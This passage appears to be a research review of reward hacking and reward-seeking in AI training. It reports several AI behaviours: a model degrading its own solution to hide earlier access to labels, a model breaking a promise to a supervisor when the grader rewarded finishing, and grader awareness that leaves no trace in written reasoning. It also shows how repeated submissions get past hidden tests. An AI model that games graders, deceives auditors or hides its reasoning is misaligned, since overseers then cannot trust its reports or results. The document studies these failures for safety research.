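### Hidden checks and human audits

A hidden check, such as a set of tests the agent never sees, should catch a response that merely fits the visible ones. Repeated submissions can weaken this check, as GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows. Even an agent that extracts no information from the check can get past it by trying often enough. If each exploit has an independent 5% chance of passing the hidden tests, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 submissions passes. A hidden check therefore works best if the agent gets no feedback from it and the developer does not use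 it to choose among attempts.

Human audits can find exploits that no test covers, but a small audit misses rare ones. The Claude Mythos case shows why auditors need the full record of a run. The model had made its submitted solution worse, so the solution looked less suspicious, but auditors could have seen in the record that the model had accessed the labels earlier.

Written reasoning does not reveal everything either. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that looked for signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. It found them in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. People also share some of the errors they are supposed to catch; for example, an auditor who likes agreeable answers would approve sycophantic ones.

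### From exploiting a grader to siding with it

Reward hacking is a behaviour, whereas reward-seeking is a way of deciding what to do. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A simple game-playing program that earns points by driving a boat in circles is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A coding model that decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as the developer intended.

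The well-behaved coding model is a problem for verification, because its score is the same as that of a model that simply does the task. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one option and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite.
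2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their choices.

If the documents had described only the grader's preferences, a model might have inferred that the developer shared them. Describing the developer's preferences as conflicting with the grader's rules out that inference. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

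The method was tested on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. It usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at four points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

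| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Before reading any documents, it already broke the promise at about the 87% rate in the table, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

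Højmark and colleagues also measured neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, o3's preference for the grader's style grew during training, while its preferences in conflicts between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

Training on reward hacking strengthened the effect. On one style choice, the average shift towards the option the grader favoured rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Models that learn to exploit graders evidently don't all become equally sensitive to what graders favour.

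*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does suggest that training on verifiable rewards doesn't necessarily produce reward-seeking.

Training on overt reward hacking may also increase misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike the training tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence for this, including a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Inoculation prompting, the remedy for this failure, permits the exploit in the training prompt. The model is then rewarded for something the prompt allowed, so training is less likely to teach it to go against its instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe the protection as partial. Redwood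 Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is more hopeful that such prompts can help well-intentioned models earn nearly as much reward as reward-seekers, and considers it far from certain that reward-seekers will arise.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training should discourage narrow tricks, since a trick that works in one environment often fails in the next. But it is unlikely to solve the problem, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every environment.

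Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced in about 100 updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced in all 1,000. With 100 environments, the habit can be reinforced in only about 10 updates, but the strategy can still be reinforced in all 1,000. The general strategy can therefore start out much rarer than the habit and still become more common.

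*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reward-seeking comes to dominate. When reward-seeking starts out less probable, more diverse training can still make it dominate, and the boundary where this happens is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test the argument about diverse training.

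Careful reading and sound arithmetic are also useful in almost every environment, so varied training is not bad in itself. It becomes a problem if the environments share a weakness in how they grade, or if the model can satisfy all the graders by working out what they check. Adding environments with more reliable graders would remove many exploits. But if a model does the right thing only because a grader rewards it, perfect grading during training does not show how it will behave when nobody is grading.

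### When a modest proxy helps

Imperfect rewards often work well in practice. In the web-page experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, text and image similarity rose along with the layout score that guided the loop. In a larger example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, with public benchmarks as the score.

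A benchmark for deception is a proxy for honesty, so the agents could have found methods that helped only on the benchmark. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. Researchers already understand these problems well enough to measure them, and proxies are probably most reliable for such problems.

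Shapira and colleagues' result for training helps to explain why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. For the optimum with a KL penalty, the share of flawed responses changes by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Suppose half of all responses are sound and always score 1. The other half are flawed, and nine in ten of these score 0, but one in ten exploits the grader and scores 3. On average the sound responses score higher, 1 against 0.3.

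| Strength of the penalty | Average reward | Sound responses |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.65 | 50% |
| β = 2 | 1.00 | 55% |
| β = 1 | 1.55 | 48% |
| β = 1/3 | 2.95 | 2% |

Light optimisation helps because it mainly removes the responses that score 0, but strong optimisation makes the rare exploits common. Either a strong penalty or early stopping keeps training in the useful range. The average reward rises throughout training, so deciding when to stop requires a separate check on the responses.

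In this example, the proxy would stay useful under any amount of optimisation if the model never produced the exploits. A more capable model is more likely to produce them, so a grader that works for one model may fail with the next. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes this as a cycle in the training of coding agents. A verifier helps the model improve until the model outpaces it and reward hacking may begin. A better verifier then makes the reward useful again for a while.

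An outcome measure outside the training loop can show when a reward needs replacing. Ding and colleagues describe Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code for another training process. Eureka keeps new reward code only if the training that uses it measurably improves. This requires a reliable measure of the final outcome, but that measure can be much slower than the reward because the system uses it only to judge the reward, not every response.
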